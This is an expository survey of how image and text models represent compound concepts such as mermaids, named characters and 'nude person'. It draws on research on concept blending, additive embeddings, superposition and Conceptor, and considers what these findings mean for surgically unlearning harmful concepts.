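Fictional concepts differ in how much someone unfamiliar with them can learn from a description of their parts. Three useful groups are transparent hybrids, variants of a category with their own rules, and named individuals.

A mermaid is such a simple hybrid that someone who had never heard of one could draw it recognisably from the description "a woman's upper body with a fish's tail". A unicorn is nearly as simple, but "a horse with a horn" leaves out that unicorns are usually white and that the horn grows from the forehead.

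A vampire is a variant of a familiar category, the person. It looks much like one, and "a dead person who drinks blood" is a reasonable short description. But nobody could infer from that description that a vampire casts no reflection or that a stake through the heart kills it. People learn these rules from stories, and the rules vary between stories. These rules resemble the emergent properties of "pet bird", most of which people remembered rather than inferred.

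Pikachu, the best-known creature in the Pokémon games and cartoons, is a named individual. It is a yellow, mouse-like animal with red cheeks, a tail shaped like a lightning bolt and electrical powers, but an artist working only from this description would probably draw a different yellow mouse. Pikachu has a particular face and particular proportions. People learn these details from many pictures of the character, and fans would notice if an artist got them wrong.

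A named individual may therefore be closer to an exemplar than to a modified prototype. People who recognise Pikachu can compare a new picture with the ones they remember, without first imagining a mouse and making it yellow. This could be true even if its designer began with a real animal and added one feature at a time. This argument is based on how people encounter such characters, and none of the drawing experiments tested it.

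A fictional concept can end up very different from the familiar ones it combines. Ward's *Creative Cognition, Conceptual Combination, and the Creative Writing of Stephen R. Donaldson* discusses one example, Thomas Covenant, the hero of a series of fantasy novels. Donaldson had wanted since 1969 to write about a man who rejects fantasy, but he made no progress until 1972, when he decided that the man should have leprosy. The disease can destroy feeling in the hands and feet, so Covenant must constantly check himself for injuries. When he finds himself in a world that seems to cure him, he fears that believing in it will make him careless.

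Neither "unbeliever" nor "leper" contains this conflict. Donaldson spent three months working out what followed from combining them, drawing on his childhood in India, where his father worked with people who had leprosy. Ward cautions that an author's recollection cannot show that combining ideas caused the success. It is also limited evidence of how the concept is stored, because Donaldson started with two ideas, while readers meet a man with a name, a history and two missing fingers.

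The three kinds overlap. Dracula is both a vampire and a named individual, and Ariel from Disney's *The Little Mermaid* is a mermaid whom many viewers could tell apart from other mermaids. Some individuals, such as Harry Potter, are known mainly from text, and researchers have tried to remove knowledge of him from a language model.

### Asking an image model to blend two concepts

Image models can also produce hybrids, but the result depends heavily on how the two concepts are combined. Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared four ways of making Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a single thing from two prompts, such as "lion" and "cat". None of them required further training:

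- **Averaging** takes the midpoint of the two prompts' embeddings and uses it as the prompt.
- **Switching** starts the image with one prompt and changes to the other partway through.
- **Alternating** swaps between the two prompts from one denoising step to the next.
- **Splitting** gives one prompt to the first part of the U-Net, which compresses the developing image, and the other to the part that expands it again.

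A hundred people aged 19 to 25 ranked the four results for each of 22 pairs, from 1 for the best blend to 4 for the worst. They knew the two prompts but not which method had made each image. The average ranks were:

| Kind of pair | Averaging | Switching | Alternating | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, such as lion and cat | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| Different classes, such as rocket and carrot | 2.76 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
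| Parts of a compound word, such as tea and pot | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| A portrait and a famous painting | 3.23 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| Two landmarks | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| All pairs | 2.75 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 |

Switching and alternating tied for first place overall, and averaging came last. Averaging did well for things of the same class, perhaps because they already look similar. But it also won easily for a turtle and broccoli, with an average rank of 1.44, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation. For "car" and "lego bricks", it produced a mostly ordinary car. Olearo and colleagues note that a point halfway between two embeddings is not guaranteed to correspond to a sensible mixture of the two things.

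The order of the prompts often determined which concept supplied the frame. In switching, the first prompt sets the overall shape and the second adds detail, and splitting has a similar bias towards the first prompt. Reversing "peacock" and "eagle" could therefore turn a peacock with an eagle's beak into an eagle with a peacock's plumage. Shen and Gil's students, by contrast, appear to have chosen the frame based on what the objects were.

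Some of the failures did not really merge the two concepts into one object. When the model switched from "tea" to "pot", the image stayed mostly tea. Alternating between the same words gave an image with both tea and a pot, and alternating between "bull" and "pit" gave what looked like a bull in a pit.

The rankings show which method people preferred, not whether any of the blends was good. Olearo and colleagues also chose the most appealing of ten images for each method, so an ordinary user would get worse results on average. More importantly for the question of storage, all four methods impose the combination from outside, so a model that can draw a lion-cat from two prompts does not necessarily represent a unicorn as a horse plus a horn.

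### When a description leads to a known character

Image models sometimes produce a specific thing they have learned when a prompt only combines general features. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues showed that image and video models can produce well-known copyrighted characters from prompts that never name them. It can be enough to describe the character's appearance, or sometimes just to give a couple of general words associated with the character.

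Olearo and colleagues saw hints of something similar. When they combined a portrait of a man with Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, three of the four methods made the man look like Van Gogh, although the painting contains no portrait. They suggest that the model had seen many of his self-portraits and linked his face with his style. The other famous paintings did not have this effect. Using "bull" and "pit" as separate prompts also produced an animal that somewhat resembled a pit bull, although neither prompt mentioned a dog. That was a single image, so the resemblance may have been a coincidence.

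A description may evoke a character for at least two reasons. The model may represent the character as a unit that several of its features can together activate. Or the character may appear in so many of the training pictures associated with the description's words that the model draws it by default. In both cases, the model produces a familiar character when the prompt leaves room for a new one. People inventing aliens also fall back on what comes to mind easily, but the underlying process may be different.

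How someone invented a concept does not determine how a mind or model stores it. The first person to imagine a mermaid may have joined a woman to a fish, but a child who grows up with mermaid films can remember mermaids directly, much as people remember wooden spoons. An image model trained on many pictures captioned "mermaid" could likewise learn the whole creature under that name, reuse what it has learned about women and fish, or do some of both. We cannot tell which from the history of the idea or from a convincing picture of a mermaid.

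## What "stored as a base plus a modifier" can mean

Saying that a model stores "mermaid" as a woman plus a fish's tail can mean that the picture looks like a combination, that the model computes the combination when it processes the prompt, or that one vector is roughly the sum of two others. A model could also have a separate feature for mermaids in addition to its features for women and tails, or it could have learned mermaids as a single concept. These possibilities require different evidence, and they matter for erasure because what an editor would need to remove depends on which is true.

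### Composed pictures and composed computations

The weakest claim is only about the output. It says that viewers can reliably see both parts in the picture, such as a woman's upper body and a fish's tail for "mermaid". A picture of a frankfurter for "hot dog" does not meet this standard, because viewers cannot find the parts in it. A model that had memorised a single painting of a mermaid would meet it, so meeting it is not evidence of how the model stores the concept.

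A stronger claim is that the model computes the compound from its parts when prompted. This resembles compositionality, the idea at issue in the pet fish argument that the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) extends the idea to road signs, where the same arrow or red circle means much the same thing on many signs. An image model would be compositional in this sense if its internal response to "nude person" depended only on its responses to "nude" and "person" and on how the prompt joins them.

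Researchers could support the claim that a model stores a compound as a base plus a modifier by showing that the model draws combinations missing from its training data, and that changing its response to one word changes every compound with that word in the expected way. They would have evidence against the claim if the model could still draw the compound after they disabled one of its parts, or if it drew familiar combinations well but failed on equally simple new ones.

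A model can compute a compound from parts, but the parts need not survive in the result. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of composed representation. Some literally contain their parts, as the formula "P & Q" contains a "P". Others do not, but a reliable process can build them from their parts and recover those parts again. For example, a Gödel code turns logical formulas into numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by factorising 1944, but none of its digits stands for "not", and deleting a digit gives an unrelated number. A model that represents compounds this way could combine concepts perfectly and still contain no modifier that an editor could remove.

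A compound can also have several names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a separate, disputed principle, reverse compositionality, under which expressions with the same meaning must have the same structure and matching parts. "Book thief" and "biblioklept" would then differ in meaning. If the principle fails inside a model, "unicorn" and "a horse with a horn" may produce the same internal state by different routes, and an edit that blocks one may leave the other open.

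### Vectors that add up

Additive storage is the more specific claim that the compound's vector is close to the base's vector plus the modifier's vector. An early example comes from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), where the vectors for "Russian" and "river" sum to nearly the vector for "Volga River". Training makes each word's vector reflect, on a logarithmic scale, which words tend to appear near it. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum works like "and", favouring words that are likely to appear near both "Russian" and "river".

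*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) also considers combining the two vectors by weighted sum, by number-by-number multiplication, and by dilation, which stretches one vector in the direction of the other. Under multiplication, the modifier changes each base by a different amount, so an editor could not remove it by subtracting the same vector from every compound.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, describe a test for additive storage. They take many items with known attributes, leave one out, and find the attribute vectors whose sums best fit the rest. They then add the vectors for the missing item's attributes and compare the sum with its real vector. As a control, they repeat this with shuffled attributes. If the true attributes predict missing items much better than shuffled ones, that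 supports additive storage. A large error counts against it, and Guo and colleagues argue that addition cannot capture phrases such as "hot dog", whose meaning does not come from its parts.

According to *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026), the vectors of real compounds are much shorter than plain addition predicts. This counts against a plain sum but not against a weighted one, such as the average, which points in the same direction as the plain sum but is half as long.

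There is also a theoretical reason to expect addition. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what an image encoder must be like if simple linear classifiers can read concepts from its vectors. They set three requirements:

- The classifiers can express every combination of concepts.
- They are right about combinations that were absent from their training.
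- Training them on a different adequate sample gives the same probabilities.

Uselis and colleagues prove that, for concepts with two values each and a standard training method, the classifiers can succeed only if the encoder's vectors are sums with one term per concept. Changes in different concepts must also be at right angles, as with the change from red to blue and the change from square to circle. Conversely, vectors with this structure are enough for the classifiers to succeed.

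The proof describes an ideal that real encoders only approach. Sums of this kind explained about 40 to 60% of the variation in the encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested. The theorem also covers reading concepts from images, not generating images from concepts.

A plain sum also does not record how its parts relate. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a duck sitting on a capybara would have the same sum as a capybara sitting on a duck. Similarly, a nude statue beside a clothed person would have the same sum as a clothed statue beside a nude person. A network that draws both scenes in either pair correctly must therefore store more than the sum.

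One possibility is that the network transforms a concept's vector with a different matrix for each role the concept plays. The same concept then has several vectors, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. If a layer copies information about "nude" onto the next word, "person", in transformed form, an editor who removes the original vector for "nude" may leave the copy intact. Wattenberg and Viégas consider this plausible given how transformers work, but they describe their analysis as speculative.

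### Separate features and whole concepts

A conjunctive feature is active for the compound but not for the base or the modifier alone. It can exist alongside additive storage, so finding one does not show that the model lacks separate parts for the base and the modifier. The best evidence for such a feature would be that switching it off damages "nude person" without affecting people or other uses of "nude". If switching it off changes nothing, the feature may just be an artifact of the tool that found it.

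That tool is often a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can mislead. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and describe the square with one. Training rewards descriptions with fewer active features, so the larger dictionary tends to include "blue square" even though the model still represents colour and shape separately.

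Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder to break down the features that a first autoencoder had found in GPT-2, a small language model. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Across all features, the parts explained about 55% of the variation. A concept that seems whole can therefore have recognisable parts that leave much of it unexplained.

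The remaining claim is that the model stores the compound as a whole, as people may remember Pikachu. Details that the parts do not predict, such as the character's exact face, would be evidence for this, as would a compound that survives when researchers disable its parts. Accurately predicting the compound's vector by adding the parts' vectors would be evidence against it, although the model could still store a separate copy of the compound.

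### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, separates two ways in which a network can spread information over many neurons. They are easiest to see with neurons that are either on or off. Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, and a network could represent them in at least three ways:

| Code | Neurons | What an editor can remove by disabling one neuron |
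|---|---|---|
| One neuron per combination | 16 | Red squares only |
| One neuron per colour and per shape | 8 | Red, in every shape |
| An arbitrary pattern for each combination | 4 | Nothing meaningful: eight combinations turn into others |

The code with eight neurons is an example of composition, because independent features combine to describe an object. The code with four neurons is an extreme case of superposition, in which a network represents more items than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several items.

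Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same capacity. A set of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can be at most m. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent up to 2^m items, but simple linear methods cannot generally pick them out.

Networks can mix the two when most features are absent most of the time. Many combinations of features then rarely occur, so the network can use their patterns to represent other features. "Nude" and "person" could therefore be separate features that combine properly but still overlap with each other and with unrelated concepts.

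The code with 16 neurons also shows how researchers can find a part that the model does not use. They often look for parts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activity. A probe could detect red by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and the other red shapes, even though no neuron or feature represents red itself. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of composition unless changing what it detects also changes the model's output.

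### Three places to cut

A small example shows how the form of storage affects the damage. Suppose the base vector b and the modifier vector m each have length 1, and the compound is b + m. Their overlap, c, is the cosine of the angle between them, so c is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. An editor erases a direction by projection, which removes the component along that direction from every vector.

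If the editor removes the modifier's direction, the base b and the compound b + m both become b − cm, which has length √(1−c²). The model then treats "nude person" exactly like "person", as intended, but the edit also damages the base.

The editor could instead remove the direction of the whole compound, b + m. This reduces the compound to zero, but it also changes the base to (b − m)/2 and the modifier to (m − b)/2. These vectors each have length √((1−c)/2) and point in opposite directions, so the model can no longer vary the base and the modifier independently.

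A third option exists if the compound also has a separate conjunctive feature at right angles to both parts. Removing this feature leaves b and m unchanged. The table shows how much of the original length remains:

| Direction removed | Base left, c = 0 | Base left, c = 0.3 | Base left, c = 0.8 | Modifier left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | None |
| Whole compound | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.32 | Same as the base |
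| Separate conjunctive feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | All |

Additive storage therefore favours cutting the modifier rather than the whole compound, because the base keeps at least 1.4 times as much of its length whenever c is zero or more. In the encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested, the average overlap between different concepts was only about 0.09 to 0.12, which would leave the base almost intact. But their concepts included largely unrelated pairs, such as shape and position. "Nude" and "person" probably overlap more, since most nude figures in pictures are people.

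The main drawback of removing the modifier is that the model also loses its other uses, such as nude statues, life drawings and anatomical illustrations. Removing it also weakens other concepts that overlap with it, in the same way that it weakens the base.

Removing a conjunctive feature may not be enough to unlearn the compound. It harms neither the base nor the modifier, but their sum b + m remains, and later layers may still be able to generate the compound from it without the feature.

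Vector lengths are only a rough guide to the resulting pictures, because later layers may compensate for a weakened vector or amplify a small change. In principle, an oblique projection can avoid the loss to the base by sending m to zero while leaving b unchanged, as long as the two do not point along the same line. However, it stretches some other vectors by a factor of up to 1/√(1−c²), or 1.67 at c = 0.8.

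In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a method that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the unwanted concept but preserves the statistical relationship between the vectors and a chosen label. They prove that preserving this relationship makes no difference if someone then trains a new linear classifier without regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. It can matter when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do after an edit to the middle of a generator. The editor still has to choose in advance which label to use.

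Editing a single picture avoids the wider loss. *Concept Lancet* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) writes a prompt's vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. To turn a cat into a dog, it replaces the "cat" vector with the "dog" vector and keeps the weight. To remove a concept, it replaces the concept's vector with one made from empty sentences. In one editing system, the method more than halved unwanted changes to the picture's structure compared with adding a vector of fixed size. The result suggests that sums describe these vectors well enough to be useful, but the method does not erase the modifier from the model.

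### The argument for surgical unlearning

The hope of removing a harmful compound by editing only what was added to a harmless base rests on five premises:

1. The harmful concept is a compound.
2. The model represents its parts separably.
3. The harm lies in the modifier or in the link between the parts.
4. An editor can change that part alone.
5. The compound does not return from what the model keeps.

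"Nude person" clearly meets the first premise. Pikachu may not, if the model has learned the character as a whole. Additive storage would meet the second premise, but a model that only computes compounds from their parts might not, as the Gödel code shows.

Where the harm lies depends partly on what the operator wants to forbid. A service that bans all nudity can treat the modifier as the harmful part. But in a fake picture of a named politician in handcuffs, the politician and the handcuffs are both harmless, and only the link between them is a problem. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with chemistry and cybersecurity, where a model may combine harmless information for a harmful purpose. Removing that information would also remove its beneficial uses.

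The premise that an editor can change one part alone may fail because of overlap, superposition or echo features. A later section gives a theorem on the limits that overlap imposes. The last premise could still fail even if the edit were perfectly isolated, because a model that keeps the parts may be able to combine them again.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified example in which a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a cat that is also big and striped. If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly but keeps "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras, a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. The same would be true of a model that had never seen the word "tiger" in training, so better erasure of the word would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter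 the model's inputs and outputs.

This argument rests on a made-up example and applies to some compounds more than others. A short description may recover a mermaid but is unlikely to recover Pikachu's exact face if the model has really lost it. The compounds that best fit the base-plus-modifier pattern are therefore the easiest to rebuild.

The last two premises are hard to satisfy together. Removing only a link or a conjunctive feature does the least damage, but both parts remain in the model and can be recombined. Recombination is harder if the modifier itself is removed, but the model then loses every other use of it. Barez and colleagues warn of the same problem in language models, which may rebuild a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge they retain.

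Checking that the model no longer responds to the compound's name is not enough to test the last premise. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that training can leave a model with "derived capabilities" that go beyond the original examples. For example, a model may stop giving a fact directly but still reveal it when someone rephrases the question.

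*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more demanding test, which is to remove a scientific result from a model, supply only basic tools and axioms, and check whether the model can derive the result again. The paper treats success as evidence that a model can make discoveries, but in erasure it would mean that the edit had failed. An equivalent test for an image model would ask for the compound using only descriptions of its base and modifier, and use a detector to check whether the compound had returned.

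## Compound concepts inside image models

Most tests of whether image models represent a base and its modifier separably have used versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion or very small models trained on coloured shapes. The few tests on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 mainly concern how these models encode the prompt.

### Rewriting a concept as a sum of words

One way to look for the parts of a concept is to search for other words that together produce the same pictures. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang et al., 2023) does this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a method called Conceptor.

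To analyse "snake", Conceptor starts from 100 images that the model generated for that word. A small neural network gives each token in the text encoder's vocabulary a weight of zero or more. The weighted sum of the token embeddings then acts as an invented word, w*:

w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀, where no weight α is negative

Training adjusts the token weights until the prompt "a photo of a w*" helps the model predict the noise added to the snake images. A penalty makes a few tokens dominate the sum, and the final version keeps the 50 tokens with the largest weights. Chefer and colleagues analysed 188 concepts this way, including animals, professions, emotions and phrases such as "elegance on a plate".

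They also identified which tokens mattered for a single picture. They removed one token at a time, regenerated the picture from the same starting noise, and dropped any token whose removal barely changed it. For one picture of a snake, only "twisted" and "gecko" remained. A camel got its colour and texture from "cashmere", and some sweet peppers got their shape from "fingers". A construction crane changed shape when they reduced the weight of "stork", although no bird appeared in the picture.

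Adding the modifier "twisted" to the base concept "gecko" is a reasonable way to produce an image of a snake. But few people would describe a snake as a twisted gecko, so someone editing a model should not assume that it breaks concepts down the way a dictionary would.

For categories of people, the sums consisted largely of famous examples. "President" became a mixture of Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton and Washington. In one picture of a president, removing "Trump" left someone who looked like Obama. Without the famous names, the sums reproduced the original pictures much less well. For "painter", 67 of 100 pictures had at least one famous artist's name among their essential tokens.

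Conceptor's reconstructions were close to the originals. Their average similarity, measured with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, was 86.2, compared with 83.0 for the best alternative method. FID, which measures how much two collections of pictures differ, was 9.8 for Conceptor and 18.2 for the next best method, while two sets of Stable Diffusion's own pictures of these concepts had an FID of 7.1.

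The model may not store a concept as the sum that reproduces it. Conceptor can only return sums, so it would return one even for a concept that the model had learned as a whole. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in an embedding, so many different sums give the same vector. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the analysis of concrete concepts with new images, an average of 80% of the top ten tokens stayed the same, but only 58% of all fifty. They attribute this stability to the weight-setting network and the penalty, so some of it may come from the method rather than Stable Diffusion.

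The invented word also differs from the model's own vector for the concept. It helped the model predict noise better than the real word did, partly because it picked up details of style as well. Tokens can also have a different effect when combined. On its own, "link" produces Link, a video game character, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides.

Conceptor therefore shows that Stable Diffusion can produce a snake from other concepts, but not that it does so when the prompt contains "snake", or that the vector for "snake" is a sum of other vectors. A later method, in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026), learns separate vectors for the objects and attributes in a single picture. It has to constrain the embedding space to make these vectors combine with positive weights, which suggests that the space does not reliably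 have this structure already.

### When addition should work

In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) work out when two concepts should combine by addition, and test the result on Stable Diffusion. They study the score, the direction of change that would make a noisy image more probable given the prompt. Apart from a scale factor, it is the same as the model's noise prediction.

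Their condition is causal separability. Suppose that one part of an image depends only on its style and another only on its subject, and that a fixed rule can assemble the image from these parts and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the image is then a product with one factor for each part. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the score is the slope of the logarithm, so it is a sum too:

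score = style term + subject term + remainder

To find the directions that belong to a concept, Wang and colleagues compare prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "a man" and "a woman". They prove that a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions. An edit then replaces only the part of the score that lies along these directions:

edited score = (I − P) × score of the original prompt + P × score of the new prompt

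Here P is the projection onto the concept's directions, and I − P keeps everything else.

Ten people compared pictures from three methods for 49 unlikely pairs of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They preferred Concept Algebra in 48% of cases, ordinary prompting in 16%, and adding the style's whole score without a projection in 16%. In the remaining 20%, they judged all three pictures bad.

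The method fails when the condition does not hold. Wang and colleagues tried to turn a female nurse into a man using the direction from a doe to a buck, but failed. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the picture shows sex independently of species. Like the linguists' example "skilful", "male" adds something different to each base. Nudity probably depends only partly on the base. The beach a model draws need not depend on whether the person on it is clothed, but what nudity looks like depends on the body.

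These results are evidence that the model's predictions have an additive structure for separable concepts. The method has to find the directions again for each noisy image during generation, so it does not provide a fixed modifier vector that an editor could delete.

Simply adding scores worked better in a more controlled test. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, trained small models to draw two handwritten digits side by side, then asked for eight pairs that were missing from the training images. They either gave the model both digits at once or added the guidance difference for the left digit to the one for the right. Adding reduced the number of wrong pictures, out of 2,400, from 323 to 171 for a diffusion model and from 158 to 99 for a flow-matching model, a related kind of generator.

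Adding the model's responses to the two digits would have made no difference if its response to the pair were already their sum, so even this simple model does not handle new pairs in a purely additive way. The sum probably helped because the digits occupy different halves of the picture, which nearly satisfies the condition of causal separability, whereas a painting style affects the whole picture.

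Doan and colleagues also found that the choice mattered only during a short part of generation. The diffusion model gained most when they used the sum during the first 15% of the steps, and the flow-matching model from about 10% to 25% of the way through. These models therefore seem to determine early in generation how the digits combine, before they draw the details.

Concept Lancet, the editing method described earlier, tests addition on ordinary pictures. Luo and colleagues built a library of 5,078 concepts and averaged the embeddings of about 30 sentences to get each concept's vector. A vision-language model picks the concepts for each picture's weighted sum. For a picture of an orange cat sitting on a fence, the concepts with the largest weights included "cat", "fence" and "orange".

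Lengthening the list of concepts from 5 to 30 made edits cleaner, reducing unwanted visual change by 46% in one editing system but only 6% in another. The right weight for a modifier depended on the base concept. The method set the weight at 0.586 to turn an apple green and at 0.695 for a rose. At a weight of 0.9, a brown patch appeared on the apple, and at 1.5 the apple became a deformed object.

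This fits a weighted form of additive storage, in which the vector for "green" has the same direction for both objects but a different length for each. However, Concept Lancet carries over whatever the sum doesn't explain, so a good edit does not show that the sum accounts for the whole image.

### How a text encoder builds a compound

A text encoder processes the prompt in layers, and normally only the last layer's output guides the image. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from the output of earlier layers instead. They used every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (CLIP) and Deep Floyd (the language model T5). People and GPT-4V then answered roughly 66,560 questions about the images, such as whether an object had the right colour.

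In Deep Floyd, more complex prompts needed more layers:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers where correct pictures emerged |
|---|---|---|
| One object | A cow | 4 to 16 |
| One object with a colour | A yellow dolphin | 16 to 20 |
| Two objects with colours | A pink snail and an orange donut | 20 to 24 |

Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts" because the objects in the prompt appear, but not in the right relation to each other. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting. Only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud.

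Simply adding the parts together would produce roughly a bag of concepts, so the later layers must add the relation between them. The results support the view that these models compute a compound from its parts when they process the prompt. They are weaker evidence about which layer adds the relation, because the image network was never trained on early-layer output. A wrong picture may mean that the relation is already present in a form the network cannot use.

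The order in which two nouns appeared depended on the text encoder. In Deep Floyd, which uses T5, the noun that the other grammatically depends on tended to appear first, even when it came second in the sentence. In Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, the first noun in the sentence usually appeared first. The psychologists' model of compounds uses grammar to identify the base, so T5 is closer to that model than CLIP is.

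Uncommon animals also took more layers to appear. Common ones such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate pictures of uncommon ones, such as a small antelope called a dik-dik, came mostly from the top layers. In Deep Floyd, the pictures progressed from a generic animal to a mammal and then to the right species. This could be a base gaining modifiers, or just a picture becoming more detailed. In Stable Diffusion, the first meaningful picture was already close to the final animal, so not every encoder builds up a rare concept this way.

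### Combinations missing from the training images

Stable Diffusion 2.1 can draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked it for pandas in other colours, but it changed the background or lighting instead. They suspect that its training set contained no such pandas, but the set is too large to check easily. They therefore trained small diffusion models on shapes, where they could control every combination.

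The shapes were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The model trained on four of the eight combinations and learned to draw those first. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw new combinations that differed from a training example in only one attribute. After about 40, it suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles, which differed from every training example in at least two attributes.

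Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. A new combination needs several abilities, such as changing the colour and changing the size, and it fails if any one is missing. If the model has a chance p of learning each ability at each step, the chance that it has learned all n of them after t steps is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, for example, the model has a 64% chance of having learned one particular ability after 20 steps, but a 26% chance of having learned all three. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%. The scoring causes part of the suddenness, because a score that counts each attribute separately rises more smoothly. The model never saw small blue triangles, so it cannot have memorised them, and its ability to produce them is good evidence that it computes them from parts.

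Whether the parts separate depends on the training data. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training images were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Adding a missing combination and training further did not fix this. "Nude" may be hard for a model to separate from "person" for the same reason.

Okawa and colleagues also found that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn an attribute. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough to learn colour, while shape required more. They suggest that developers who filter out harmful images may not have to find every one. But their model could draw combinations it had no examples of, so removing pictures of a harmful compound may not be enough if its parts remain common in other pictures.

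A model can also have such an ability before ordinary prompts reveal it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, but others failed. When the researchers added the component for "blue" to the model's internal activity, or exaggerated the colour in the input, the runs succeeded consistently from about 6,000 steps.

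A similar gap appeared with photographs of faces when the training set included no women wearing hats. After 2 million steps, ordinary prompts still mostly produced women without hats, but changing the model's internal activity produced women with hats. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a compound concept, including when testing whether a concept has been erased.

The circle experiment is the clearest case of additive storage among these studies, because adding one component changed the colour as intended. But Park and colleagues made this easier by giving the model colour and size as separate inputs. A real image model has to separate them using captions, which often omit obvious details.

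To imitate captions that leave out details, Park and colleagues trained models on circles and triangles and hid the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles. As they hid it more often, requests for blue triangles gave purple ones and eventually red ones. They compare this to a large image model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Captions rarely mention that a person is clothed, so clothing may become part of a model's base concept of a person in the same way.

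### What has changed in newer models

According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), the transformer in FLUX.1 processes text and image tokens together, so information flows both ways between them. The prompt's vectors therefore change as they pass through the transformer.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined what each token's vector contains when it leaves the text encoder, mainly in a fast version of FLUX. They encoded the whole prompt, replaced all but one or a few of its vectors with meaningless padding, and generated an image from the result. The vector for "dog" from the prompt "a green dog" produced a dog with no trace of green. Of 15,950 pairs of items from the same prompt, 89% showed no sign that one item had affected the other.

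For familiar names, by contrast, a single token could be enough to produce the whole concept. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" alone produced the bridge. Of the words and names tested, 89% had at least one such token. When the researchers removed the tokens that could not produce the concept alone, at least 98% of the previously correct pictures stayed correct.

The encoder therefore outputs "green dog" in two parts but "Golden Gate Bridge" as a whole. This matches the earlier distinction between compounds that people can work out and individuals that they have to remember. Editing the vector for "green" could leave "dog" unchanged, but "Golden Gate Bridge" has no separate modifier to remove.

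The other 11% of pairs show that the separation is incomplete. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. A request for a zebra near a bus station produced a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues found that such mistakes typically involve words with more than one meaning.

This appears to conflict with the Diffusion Lens result, in which T5 joined colours to objects in its later layers. FLUX also uses T5, yet the final vector for "dog" contains no visible green. Both findings could be true if the later layers mark which words belong together without copying the colour into the noun's vector. The image network would then have to use these marks to put the colour on the right object.

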